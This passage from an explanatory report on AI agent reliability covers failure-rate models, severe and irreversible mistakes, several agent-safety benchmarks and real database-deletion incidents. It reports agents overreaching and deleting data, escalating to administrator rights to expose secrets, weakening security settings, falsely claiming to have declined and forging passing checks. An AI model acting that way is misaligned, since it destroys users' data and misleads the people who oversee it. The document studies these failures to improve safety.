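$$\text{success} = 0.5^{\,t/h}.$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. We would expect this if a task consists of many small steps, the agent has to get every one right, and it can't recover from a mistake.

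The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as (ln *p* / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon is therefore 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 39 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 1.7 minutes. If a newer model doubles the 50% horizon, the other two double as well, but the 99% horizon grows by less than two minutes.

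METR's measurements roughly agree with the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the model's prediction of 19. Across successive AI models, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

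Estimates of long horizons are uncertain too. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a margin of error from 170 to 729. METR corrected a calculation error that March, so current figures differ slightly. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These tasks also have complete instructions and clear tests of success, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones.

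The same data fit an explanation in which errors don't build up at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). This makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is almost exactly what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents could therefore fail at long tasks simply because those tasks contain harder problems.

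### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts a newer analysis of METR's data that adds one parameter to the half-life model:

$$\text{success} = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}.$$

If *k* is 1, this is the original model. If *k* is below 1, an agent that has survived so far becomes less likely to fail in the next minute, and if *k* is above 1, it becomes more likely to fail. The fitted value was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two versions give very different predictions:

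| | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the original model predicts. The six-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

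Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show that the risk falls during a task, because they compare different tasks, which may differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The risk is constant within every task. Average success is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 39% on three-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall, since success drops 13 points between one and two hours but only 6 between two and three. This happens because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at two hours. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao proves that a curve with *k* = 0.6 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

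METR's results are good evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, the agent would get six identical results on only about 3% of them. A manager with a regular two-hour job should therefore try the agent on that job several times, because the agent's success rate on it may be close to 0% or 100%.

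Repeated runs can also help settle the dispute. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the same as the chance of success on a two-hour task, which is 45% in the example above. If the risk falls during a task, starting a second run is riskier than continuing the first for another hour, so the chance of two successes equals the chance of one success on a task more than twice as long. If the risk rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

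Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. In METR's first set of tasks, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models. This comparison used only pairs of runs from different batches, to reduce the effect of faults shared by runs launched together. In METR's second set, the results pointed to a rising risk for three of five leading models. But when Zhao used only the tasks in that set that METR had timed people doing, the evidence for a rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models.

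The finding that risk rises is less certain than the argument that the curves can't show it falling. It depends on the assumptions that easy and hard tasks are equally common at every length and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If four-hour tasks are more than twice as hard as two-hour tasks, the agent could seem to make more errors as it goes on only because the longer tasks are harder. Testing this requires the same task at several lengths.

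Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them old or small, on artificial tasks of increasing length. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, looking up each one to find the next. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with chains of two or four links, but its success rate fell to 67% with eight links and 27% with 16. Across four kinds of task, a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The paper compared this pattern only with a sudden collapse and a straight-line decline, so a slowly changing risk could have looked constant.

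Longer conversations didn't explain the decline. When Mittal shortened the history that the agent could see but kept the number of steps the same, success fell faster. But in Huang and colleagues' coding experiment, removing the old conversation helped. This may be because that conversation contained out-of-date requirements, whereas Mittal's agent relied on the record of its own earlier work.

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and concluded that agents become more error-prone as a run goes on. But errors carried forward from earlier steps could produce the same fall. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at the fifth step, every later balance will be wrong too, even if the agent does the remaining sums correctly. Mittal would have to count only the first error in each run to find out whether the agent was becoming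 more error-prone.

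## Mistakes that cost more than a failed task

An agent can keep the customer records in perfect order and still do serious damage elsewhere. If it deletes the company's unpaid invoices while merging duplicates, a tidy customer table is little comfort. It helps to separate four kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Example | Could the agent still pass a test of the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing the task | It leaves 50 duplicate customers in the table | No |
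| Damaging something else | It merges the duplicates but erases notes about other customers | Yes, if the test looks only at duplicates |
| Acting on the wrong target | Told to delete a practice copy of the table, it deletes the live one | No, because the practice copy is still there |
| Doing more than was asked (overreach) | Told to delete one closed account, it deletes every closed account | Yes, because that account is gone |

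An agent can make several of these mistakes with one command. If it deletes the live table, for example, it fails the task, acts on the wrong target and damages something else.

The severity of a mistake depends on what the company loses, how many people the loss affects and how long repairs take. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them takes great effort or expense. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) give deleting records, submitting forms, sending messages and completing payments as examples, and point out that taking such an action early in a task also limits what the agent can correct later.

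Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on the surroundings. Deleting a table is a disaster unless there is a backup from last night, in which case it is only a nuisance. Some irreversible actions are trivial, such as sending a second thank-you note. Reversible mistakes can also be severe. The manager can correct a wrong price on the company's website in a minute, but by then the company may have sold hundreds of items at a loss.

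Pass-or-fail scores don't distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. Kapoor and colleagues, cited by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, observe that graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

### How a more successful agent can cost more

Suppose an ordinary failure costs the manager one hour, because she has to redo the task, and a severe one costs 100 hours, because somebody has to reconstruct the invoices. If an agent fails a share *f* of its tasks, including a share *s* that it fails severely, and a severe failure costs *C* times as much as an ordinary one, then

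$$\text{expected cost per task} = (f - s) + s \times C.$$

The following agents are invented:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 20% | 10% |
| Severe failures | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Cost of ordinary failures | 0.198 | 0.096 |
| Cost of severe failures | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Expected cost per task | 0.398 | 0.496 |

The newer agent fails half as often but takes 25% more time overall, about 30 minutes per task instead of 24. It would take less time than the older agent if a severe failure took up less than 51 times as much time as an ordinary one, or if its severe failures stayed below 0.3% of tasks. A benchmark score isn't enough to choose between the agents, because it provides only the first row of the table.

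The average may also understate the problem for a small company. Over 250 tasks, the older agent has a 39% chance of at least one severe failure and the newer one has a 63% chance. A company that couldn't survive losing its invoices should care more about these figures than about the average cost. (Rates this low are also hard to measure, since a test with a few hundred runs may contain no severe failures at all.)

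The calculation assumes that every severe mistake happens in a failed task. If the newer agent instead destroyed the invoices in 0.4% of its tasks but passed the test in each of those tasks, its failure rate would still be 10% and its expected cost would be 0.5. Four-fifths of that cost would come from tasks not counted in the failure rate.

### Whether agents take more care when more is at stake

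An agent could keep severe failures rare by being more careful when a mistake would do more damage, as the rule for asking recommends. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents do this. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of server-administration tasks, such as deleting an old version of some code, undoing a software release or silencing an alert. The researchers modelled each family on a documented accident, a known software flaw or a tool's documented behavior.

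Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 across all families. The versions combine four levels of clarity about what the user wants, four levels of clarity about which object to act on, and two levels of possible damage. The wording places the work on a contained system at the lower damage level and on a shared or live system at the higher level. The files, tools and correct action stay the same throughout.

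The agents could act without confirmation. A program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded the run as a safe success if the agent did the right thing to the right object and nothing more, as a wrong target if the agent acted on any other object, and as overreach if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary.

| Harness and model | Runs with an action | Safe success | Wrong target | Overreach | Either violation |
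|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% |

All five agents committed violations more often than they succeeded safely. Violations occurred in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% is higher because it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

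Between 84% and 95% of runs with a wrong target also count as overreach, because acting on somebody else's object usually exceeds what the user authorised. In roughly 8% to 15% of all runs, the agent overreached only on the correct target.

Cues about possible damage had little effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on a contained system and 64.0% on a shared or live one. When they acted, they succeeded safely 42.4% of the time when the possible damage was lower and 43.0% when it was higher. Explicit refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

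Some agents did become more cautious when more was at stake. The combined figures understate this because they give extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, which hardly changed its behavior. Three of the other four agents acted 3 to 5 percentage points less often, and Claude Code with Haiku asked a question in 47.1% of runs, up from 42.0%. These changes are still far too small if a mistake on a live system does many times more damage than one on a contained system.

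The test may also miss some of the agents' caution. Only the wording of the request indicated the higher stakes, so an agent that inspected the simulated system found nothing different. Ji and colleagues also put hints of a live system into the instructions with unclear intent. Agents acted in 72.3% of runs when the intent was clearest and 58.5% when it was least clear, but some of that drop could be a response to the stakes rather than to the unclear intent.

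Clarity about the target mattered much more. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of actions were safe successes and 9.6% hit a wrong target. When several objects matched a phrase such as "the old one", 8.6% were safe successes and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Managers can therefore prevent many of these mistakes by naming exactly what they want changed, but not all of them, because agents overreached in 31.4% of actions even when the target was unique.

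Overreach was also most common on tasks where a mistake affects the most people. For instance, changing a shared setting to silence one alert can silence alerts for other teams. Overreach occurred in 59.8% of runs on tasks that control how software reaches its users, and in 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. In the other seven groups, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%. The 77.2% figure is based on few task families (seven in the paper's main list, but three in its discussion of limitations).

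The results also include a real example of the trade-off between completing tasks and avoiding violations. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most violations, while Claude Code with Haiku did nothing in about half its runs. DeepSeek is the better choice only if a violation is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a task left undone. That figure treats all violations alike because UnderSpecBench doesn't measure severity. Deleting a temporary file and deleting a live route for web traffic each count as one violation.

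These percentages don't predict how often agents damage real servers. Only one of the 32 versions of each instruction is fully explicit, so the average depends on how many vague versions the researchers wrote. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, and many companies require a person to approve risky commands. But approval may offer less protection than it seems to. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests.

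### Declining, confirming and acting too soon

Sometimes an agent should not act until somebody has resolved a problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated offices, banks, travel services and similar settings. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task. The other task is the same except for a single change, such as a missing detail, two contradictory requirements or a broken tool, that means the agent should decline or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts and one that always declines both score zero on pairs.

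The researchers ran 17 models once on every task. On average, the models went ahead correctly in 80.6% of cases and held back correctly in 59.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. One of the eight task groups involves requests with unusually high stakes. The models averaged about 36% on those pairs, compared with 46% across all eight groups, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.7%. Each group has just 30 to 39 pairs, so DeepSeek may have got only two pairs right.

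Gemini and Opus reached the same overall score in different ways. Gemini went ahead correctly 90.5% of the time but held back correctly only 65.4% of the time. The figures for Opus were 76.5% and 79.0%. Suppose that one request in 20 calls for restraint and that a task wrongly left undone costs 1. Opus is then cheaper if wrongly going ahead costs more than about 20. (This is a rough estimate, because the benchmark also counts an agent as failing to hold back if it stops without explaining why, which may do no harm.)

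Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending a payment, with tasks that only produce a report. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that change something and 61.8% of the report tasks. This is consistent with UnderSpecBench's finding that agents take little account of a mistake's consequences, but it is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different tasks.

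The 17 models attempted 4,471 tasks in which they should have held back:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked, and took no critical action | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but didn't clearly decline | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last outcome occurred in 115 runs and is the most dangerous, since the user has no reason to look for damage. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already seen it in 74% of the runs where it wrongly went ahead.

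These results depend partly on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested. It judged whether the agent's final message amounted to declining, while a program checked whether the agent had taken a critical action. Language models also wrote the tasks, although three people each rated between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed. Liu and colleagues describe the critical actions as irreversible, but their program checks only whether an action changed something. In one of their examples, the action is saving a briefing as a file, which could be undone by deleting the file.

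A model that does well on this benchmark may not do well on other safety tests. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the models ranked similarly across them. None of the four covers accidental mistakes with tools, so the result is a reason for caution but only weak evidence about the two benchmarks above.

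The harness can also enforce a pause if the model doesn't pause on its own. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a check that blocks an action when the agent lacks necessary information, confirmation of the current state, or permission. In a preliminary test of 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and allowed 75% to 92% of authorised work to proceed. If it worked equally well for the invented newer agent, it would reduce the loss from severe failures by at least 0.35 per task. Needless blocks would add a loss of at most 0.25 per task, even if each were as bad as an ordinary failure. The check would therefore reduce the total loss, but only because severe failures are so harmful, and it would not help an agent that made none.

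### Unsafe behavior after ordinary errors

A missing file or a broken web page can also lead an agent to do things nobody asked for. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) use "accidental meltdown" to mean unsafe or harmful behavior that follows such an error without an attacker's involvement. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and introduced one of seven errors. These included a missing file, a lack of permission, a nonexistent web page and a site that refused repeated requests.

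Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behavior of medium or high severity. Low severity meant negligible risk, medium meant a broader or more than negligible risk, and high meant substantial consequences for privacy, security, safety or people outside the task. Agents looked through unrelated files, weakened security settings, contacted strangers and made false claims about their results. They mentioned only about half of this behavior in their final reports. Even among the actions that succeeded, they left out 41%.

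In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file. It found a log showing that it had administrator rights, then used them to print all the settings of its environment, including the secret in the file and the researchers' OpenAI key. It could have asked before using those rights, or at least read only the file it needed.

Another run, made while the researchers were preparing the study, had consequences outside the experiment. The task was to open a text file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. GPT-5.2 searched the researcher's public code projects instead and read every text file in them. One file contained a well-known set of test questions for AI safety, including requests for instructions to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

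All of these runs contained an error, and several of the errors made the task impossible, so the 64.9% is not a rate for ordinary work. It also depends on the mix of errors. More than half of GPT-5's runs with errors involved the missing web page, because the researchers tried that error with more instructions than the others. A missing piece of software led to very few problems. The count appears to include behavior that an agent planned or attempted but did not complete, and it combines medium and high severity, so the 64.9% can't be used as the rate of severe failures in the cost calculation.

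A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, did most of the grading. On 260 examples, human experts agreed with it on the type of behavior 96.5% of the time and on severity 89.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded 150 of the runs labeled as meltdowns and agreed on 82% of them. If the other 18% were all false alarms and the sample was representative, the overall meltdown rate would fall from 65% to about 53%.

The grader was probably not flagging normal work, because in 406 runs without an error it found only one behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. But Jha and colleagues included only successful runs in that check, and an agent that is struggling for some other reason may also take risks.

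The harness influenced what went wrong. GPT-5 ran in four harnesses, and 94 of its 110 false claims occurred in Codex, while 111 of its 192 planned or actual contacts with outside people occurred in HAL. A company that changes its harness may therefore exchange one kind of damage for another, even if it keeps the same model.

### Damage in runs that pass

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for damage in the existing records of 2,518 agent runs, including those that had passed. In about three-quarters of the runs, agents carried out tasks on a command line. In the rest, they repaired software or analysed biological data.

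It found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task. According to the judges, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Most destroyed files, data or databases. Many happened late in a long run, when the agent was short of space and deleted things to continue. In one case the disk was full, so the agent cleared the largest directory it could find. According to the paper, that directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved.

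In 3 to 14 of the solved runs, depending on which model did the judging, the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action. That is 0.1% to 0.6% of all the runs, about the same as the severe failure rates in the invented example. The similarity suggests that rates of this size are realistic, but it doesn't validate the example, because these actions varied in severity. The benchmark scores would not reflect any of this damage.

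The 65 is a rough count. A keyword search identified suspicious actions, and language models then judged each one in the context of the whole run. The two judges disagreed more about this measure than about any other in the study. The paper reports that a simple text search misses 77% of the unsafe actions, so the audit may have missed others if its keyword search was too narrow. The preprint still contains unfilled placeholders, another reason not to rely on the exact numbers. Even so, three solved runs with destructive actions are enough to show that passing a test doesn't rule out serious damage.

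Rahman and colleagues also found cases of false success. Some agents wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended tasks without an automatic test. A manager who relied on such a result might be worse off than if the agent had stopped, because she wouldn't know the work was unfinished.

### Accidents in ordinary use

Similar accidents have happened outside benchmarks. In probably the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a user of the software-building service Replit, reported that its agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Ji and colleagues and Jha and colleagues both cite the case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, describes the agent's commands as unauthorised, so the case involved overreach as well as damage.

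Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 accident at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent reportedly working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes, deleted the company's live database. It also deleted the backups, which made the mistake much harder to reverse. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Ji and colleagues blame an instruction that didn't enforce the intended limits. They may be right, but an agent without access to the live database couldn't have deleted it, however vague the instruction.

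Private users have had accidents too. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 report in Futurism about a man who lost his wife's family photographs after asking Claude to organise her computer. Li and colleagues describe incidents caused by the agent's limited memory. When a conversation becomes too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent then no longer has the user's instruction when it starts deleting things.

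Most of these accounts come from the people affected or from press reports, and the AI Incident Database uses the word "reportedly" for both database deletions. The accounts are good evidence that ordinary requests can end in severe losses, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks that ended safely. Ten deleted databases would be an alarming rate if agents had done 10,000 tasks, but a very low one if they had done 10 billion. The number of accidents is also uncertain, since a company that loses its database may report it publicly, while one whose agent merges a father's and son's records may never find out.

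## Whether newer and stronger models lose less

A manager whose agent deleted the wrong customer's record may hear that the next model will be more careful. The upgrade could be a newer generation, a larger model of the same generation, or the same model with more reasoning (text it writes for itself before acting). Companies often change generation, size and reasoning at once, so comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 one can't show which change helped.

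A stronger model could succeed more often under stress but still lose as large a share of its successes as a weaker one. In SWE-Shift, for instance, stronger systems completed more tasks after a change but retained about the same share of their successes as weaker systems.

### Two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the oldest from March 2024 and the newest from May 2026. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and working with files, and handled 26 airline requests from τ-bench. (The original set has 50 airline requests, but other researchers found errors in the remaining 24.)

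Each agent attempted every task five times. It also attempted the tasks with reworded instructions, failing tools and data in unfamiliar formats. After finishing, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

| Measure | What it captures | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same result, similar steps and similar costs | Little improvement |
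| Robustness | How much success survives rewording, tool failures and new formats | Modest improvement for rewording, and already near the maximum for the other two |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Better on average, but mixed for telling good runs from bad ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious that is | Markedly fewer violations |

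The overall reliability score is the average of the first three measures. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely rose on GAIA, even though the newer models were considerably more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Severe violations were rare, and the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

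The improvement in calibration doesn't necessarily help a manager decide which jobs to check. An agent that is 80% confident about every job and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it is just as confident about the jobs it got wrong. The manager needs it to be more confident about its successes than its failures. Newer models got better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent ones got worse.

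The consistency score can also hide progress. For each task, the part that concerns results is

$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. If an older agent always failed a task and a newer one succeeds three times in five, the newer one is less consistent, although most managers would prefer it. With enough attempts, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on every task and one that succeeds 80% of the time both score 0.36. Their predictability scores would also be equal, at 0.84, if each agent knew its true chance of success.

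Newer agents can therefore be more useful even if their reliability score is flat. But the flat score does reflect a real problem, because agents still fail some attempts at many tasks they can do.

The high scores for tool failures come from a mild test. The researchers' software made one call in five fail, then retried it up to three times, with the chance of success rising from 30% to 50% to 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agents faced a lasting failure in only about 2% of their calls.

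The reworded instructions kept all the original information and added typing errors, abbreviations such as "pls" and other features of casual messages. Some models still did noticeably worse, but this doesn't show how they would handle a missing fact or a changed requirement.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often no more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between attempts. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their lead was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. Only GPT-5.2 appears both with and without extra reasoning, so most of that comparison is between different models.

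Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability would make reliability redundant only if agents were perfectly accurate. They expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks, so agents will probably remain imperfect for the foreseeable future, and imperfect agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability. Their argument is sound, but it shows only that accuracy doesn't determine reliability. More capable agents could still be more reliable on average.

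More encouragingly, METR's 2025 study of task length found that success rose over time at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. METR gave its longer tasks a "messiness" score from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature that makes a task more like real work, such as a changing environment, the possibility of irreversible mistakes or scoring rules that the instructions don't spell out. However, each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict.

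If success rises by the same number of points on tidier and messier tasks, the gap between them stays the same, but newer models keep a larger share of their success on the messier ones. However, the evidence covers only fairly tidy work and models from early 2025 or before. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8.

### Reasoning, size and generation compared separately

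*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested the three kinds of improvement separately, using agents that buy products from simulated online shops. The request, the products and the right choice are the same in both of its conditions. In the clean condition, the shop presents its products neutrally. In the stressed condition, it steers customers away from the right choice, for instance by placing sponsored items first or revealing part of the price late.

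Across five model families, agents bought the right product 78.6% of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3% when the shops steered them. Li and colleagues then used 20 of the shopping tasks to compare different versions of OpenAI's models:

| Comparison | Right choice despite steering |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with low, then high reasoning | 51.7%, 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 with low, medium, then high reasoning | 11.7%, 50.0%, 48.3% |
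| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, from smallest to largest, with low reasoning | 0%, 11.7%, 51.7% |
| GPT-5 nano, mini and main, from smallest to largest | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Successive generations with low reasoning | At the floor through GPT-5, then 11.7% for GPT-5.5 and 51.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, more reasoning raises stressed success and retention and narrows the gap. With low reasoning, it always chose correctly in the neutral shop, and steering lowered its success by 48.3 points. With high reasoning, the gap is at most 10 points, because clean success can't exceed 100%. The comparisons across model sizes and generations are harder to interpret, because the weaker models may also be worse at shopping without steering.

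More reasoning wasn't enough to overcome steering in a larger shop. Li and colleagues set five tasks in a shop with 2,112 products across 88 pages. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 90.0% of attempts at the neutral version and in none of the 50 attempts with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the basic requirements but wasn't the best one.

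Another experiment shows how strongly product order affects these agents. In 60 runs in the smaller shop, agents looked at one inferior product 45 times and never bought it. When the researchers moved it to a sponsored place near the top, agents looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

The researchers recovered much of the loss with a harness that makes the agent settle the user's objective before it browses and verify its choice before it buys. In the big shop, the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with steering from zero to 80%. On a sample of the ordinary tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 11.7% to 66.7%, while Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4.2%. Training the smaller model on examples of the procedure brought it to 22.9%. A strong model can therefore fail because it stops searching too early, while a weaker one may be unable to follow the procedure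 that would help.

### Ten models with disturbed instructions and tools

*AgentPerturb* covers conditions closer to delegated work. It uses 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves many software applications. Each task has 12 disturbed versions, in which information is missing, irrelevant or wrong. The disturbance may be in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. When information is missing, the agent can ask a simulated user for it.

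On average, the ten models retained 78% of their clean score on APEX-Agents and 74% on Toolathlon. Removing information from the user's request lowered Toolathlon scores far more than any other disturbance. On APEX-Agents, several disturbances lowered scores by similar amounts, with wrong procedures lowering them slightly more than the others.

Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. The three most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, lost on average less than half as much of their clean score as the other seven. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score on APEX-Agents and 12.6% on Toolathlon.

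The index is a poor guide to individual models, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on it, yet they lost 4.4% and 46.6% of their scores on APEX-Agents. Two pairs of older and newer models also gave mixed results:

| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Clean score | Disturbed score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 | APEX-Agents | 56%, 72% | 33.3%, 52.3% | 59.5%, 72.6% |
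| GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 | Toolathlon | 24%, 16% | 18.7%, 7.1% | 77.9%, 44.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K3 | APEX-Agents | 68%, 40% | 58.4%, 39.0% | 85.9%, 97.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K3 | Toolathlon | 24%, 32% | 16.4%, 23.0% | 68.3%, 71.9% |

The newer GLM model is better on one benchmark and worse on the other, whichever measure one uses. Kimi-K3 has the highest retention of all ten models on APEX-Agents, but its disturbed score is 19 points below its predecessor's. It lost little because it started from the lowest clean score. The older Kimi model is the better choice for work like the tasks in APEX-Agents.

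With 25 tasks, retention can also change a lot by chance. GLM-5.2's clean score on Toolathlon is equivalent to four successes. With three successes and the same disturbed score, its retention would have been 59% instead of 44%.

Success rates also don't show whether an agent used more tokens to succeed. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when something was disturbed. Token use in a typical run barely changed, so the increase came from a few runs that used far more.

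### Where larger models do no better

Some studies of smaller models find little or no benefit from size. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks that require the right tool call. All but OpenAI's o4-mini are open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models.

Typing errors and rewording lowered success by less than 5 points. Misleading information about tools, such as a slow tool with "Fast" in its name, lowered it by about 40 points. An error in response to the first tool call lowered it by about 30. The table compares the small and large members of three model families:

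| Model | Clean success | Loss from misleading information | Loss from tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 67.3% | 40.9 points | 29.3 points |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 75.4% | 36.6 points | 37.7 points |
| LoopTool, 8 billion | 71.4% | 42.9 points | 29.6 points |
| LoopTool, 32 billion | 77.9% | 50.9 points | 39.6 points |
| MUA-RL, 8 billion | 67.8% | 40.1 points | 22.9 points |
| MUA-RL, 32 billion | 68.3% | 39.7 points | 21.8 points |

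These results suggest that increasing model size doesn't reliably narrow the gap in this size range. They don't prove that larger models lose more, because the margins of error are around 6 or 7 points either way. In every family, the larger model still had a higher average success rate across all the disturbances, by 3 to 8 points.

Training had a clearer effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on examples with typing errors, confusing tools and misleading descriptions. Although its training included no tool errors, the model lost 23.1 points to them, compared with 31.5 for the same model trained on clean examples. It was also less likely to give up after an error without making another call, which the model trained on clean examples often did.

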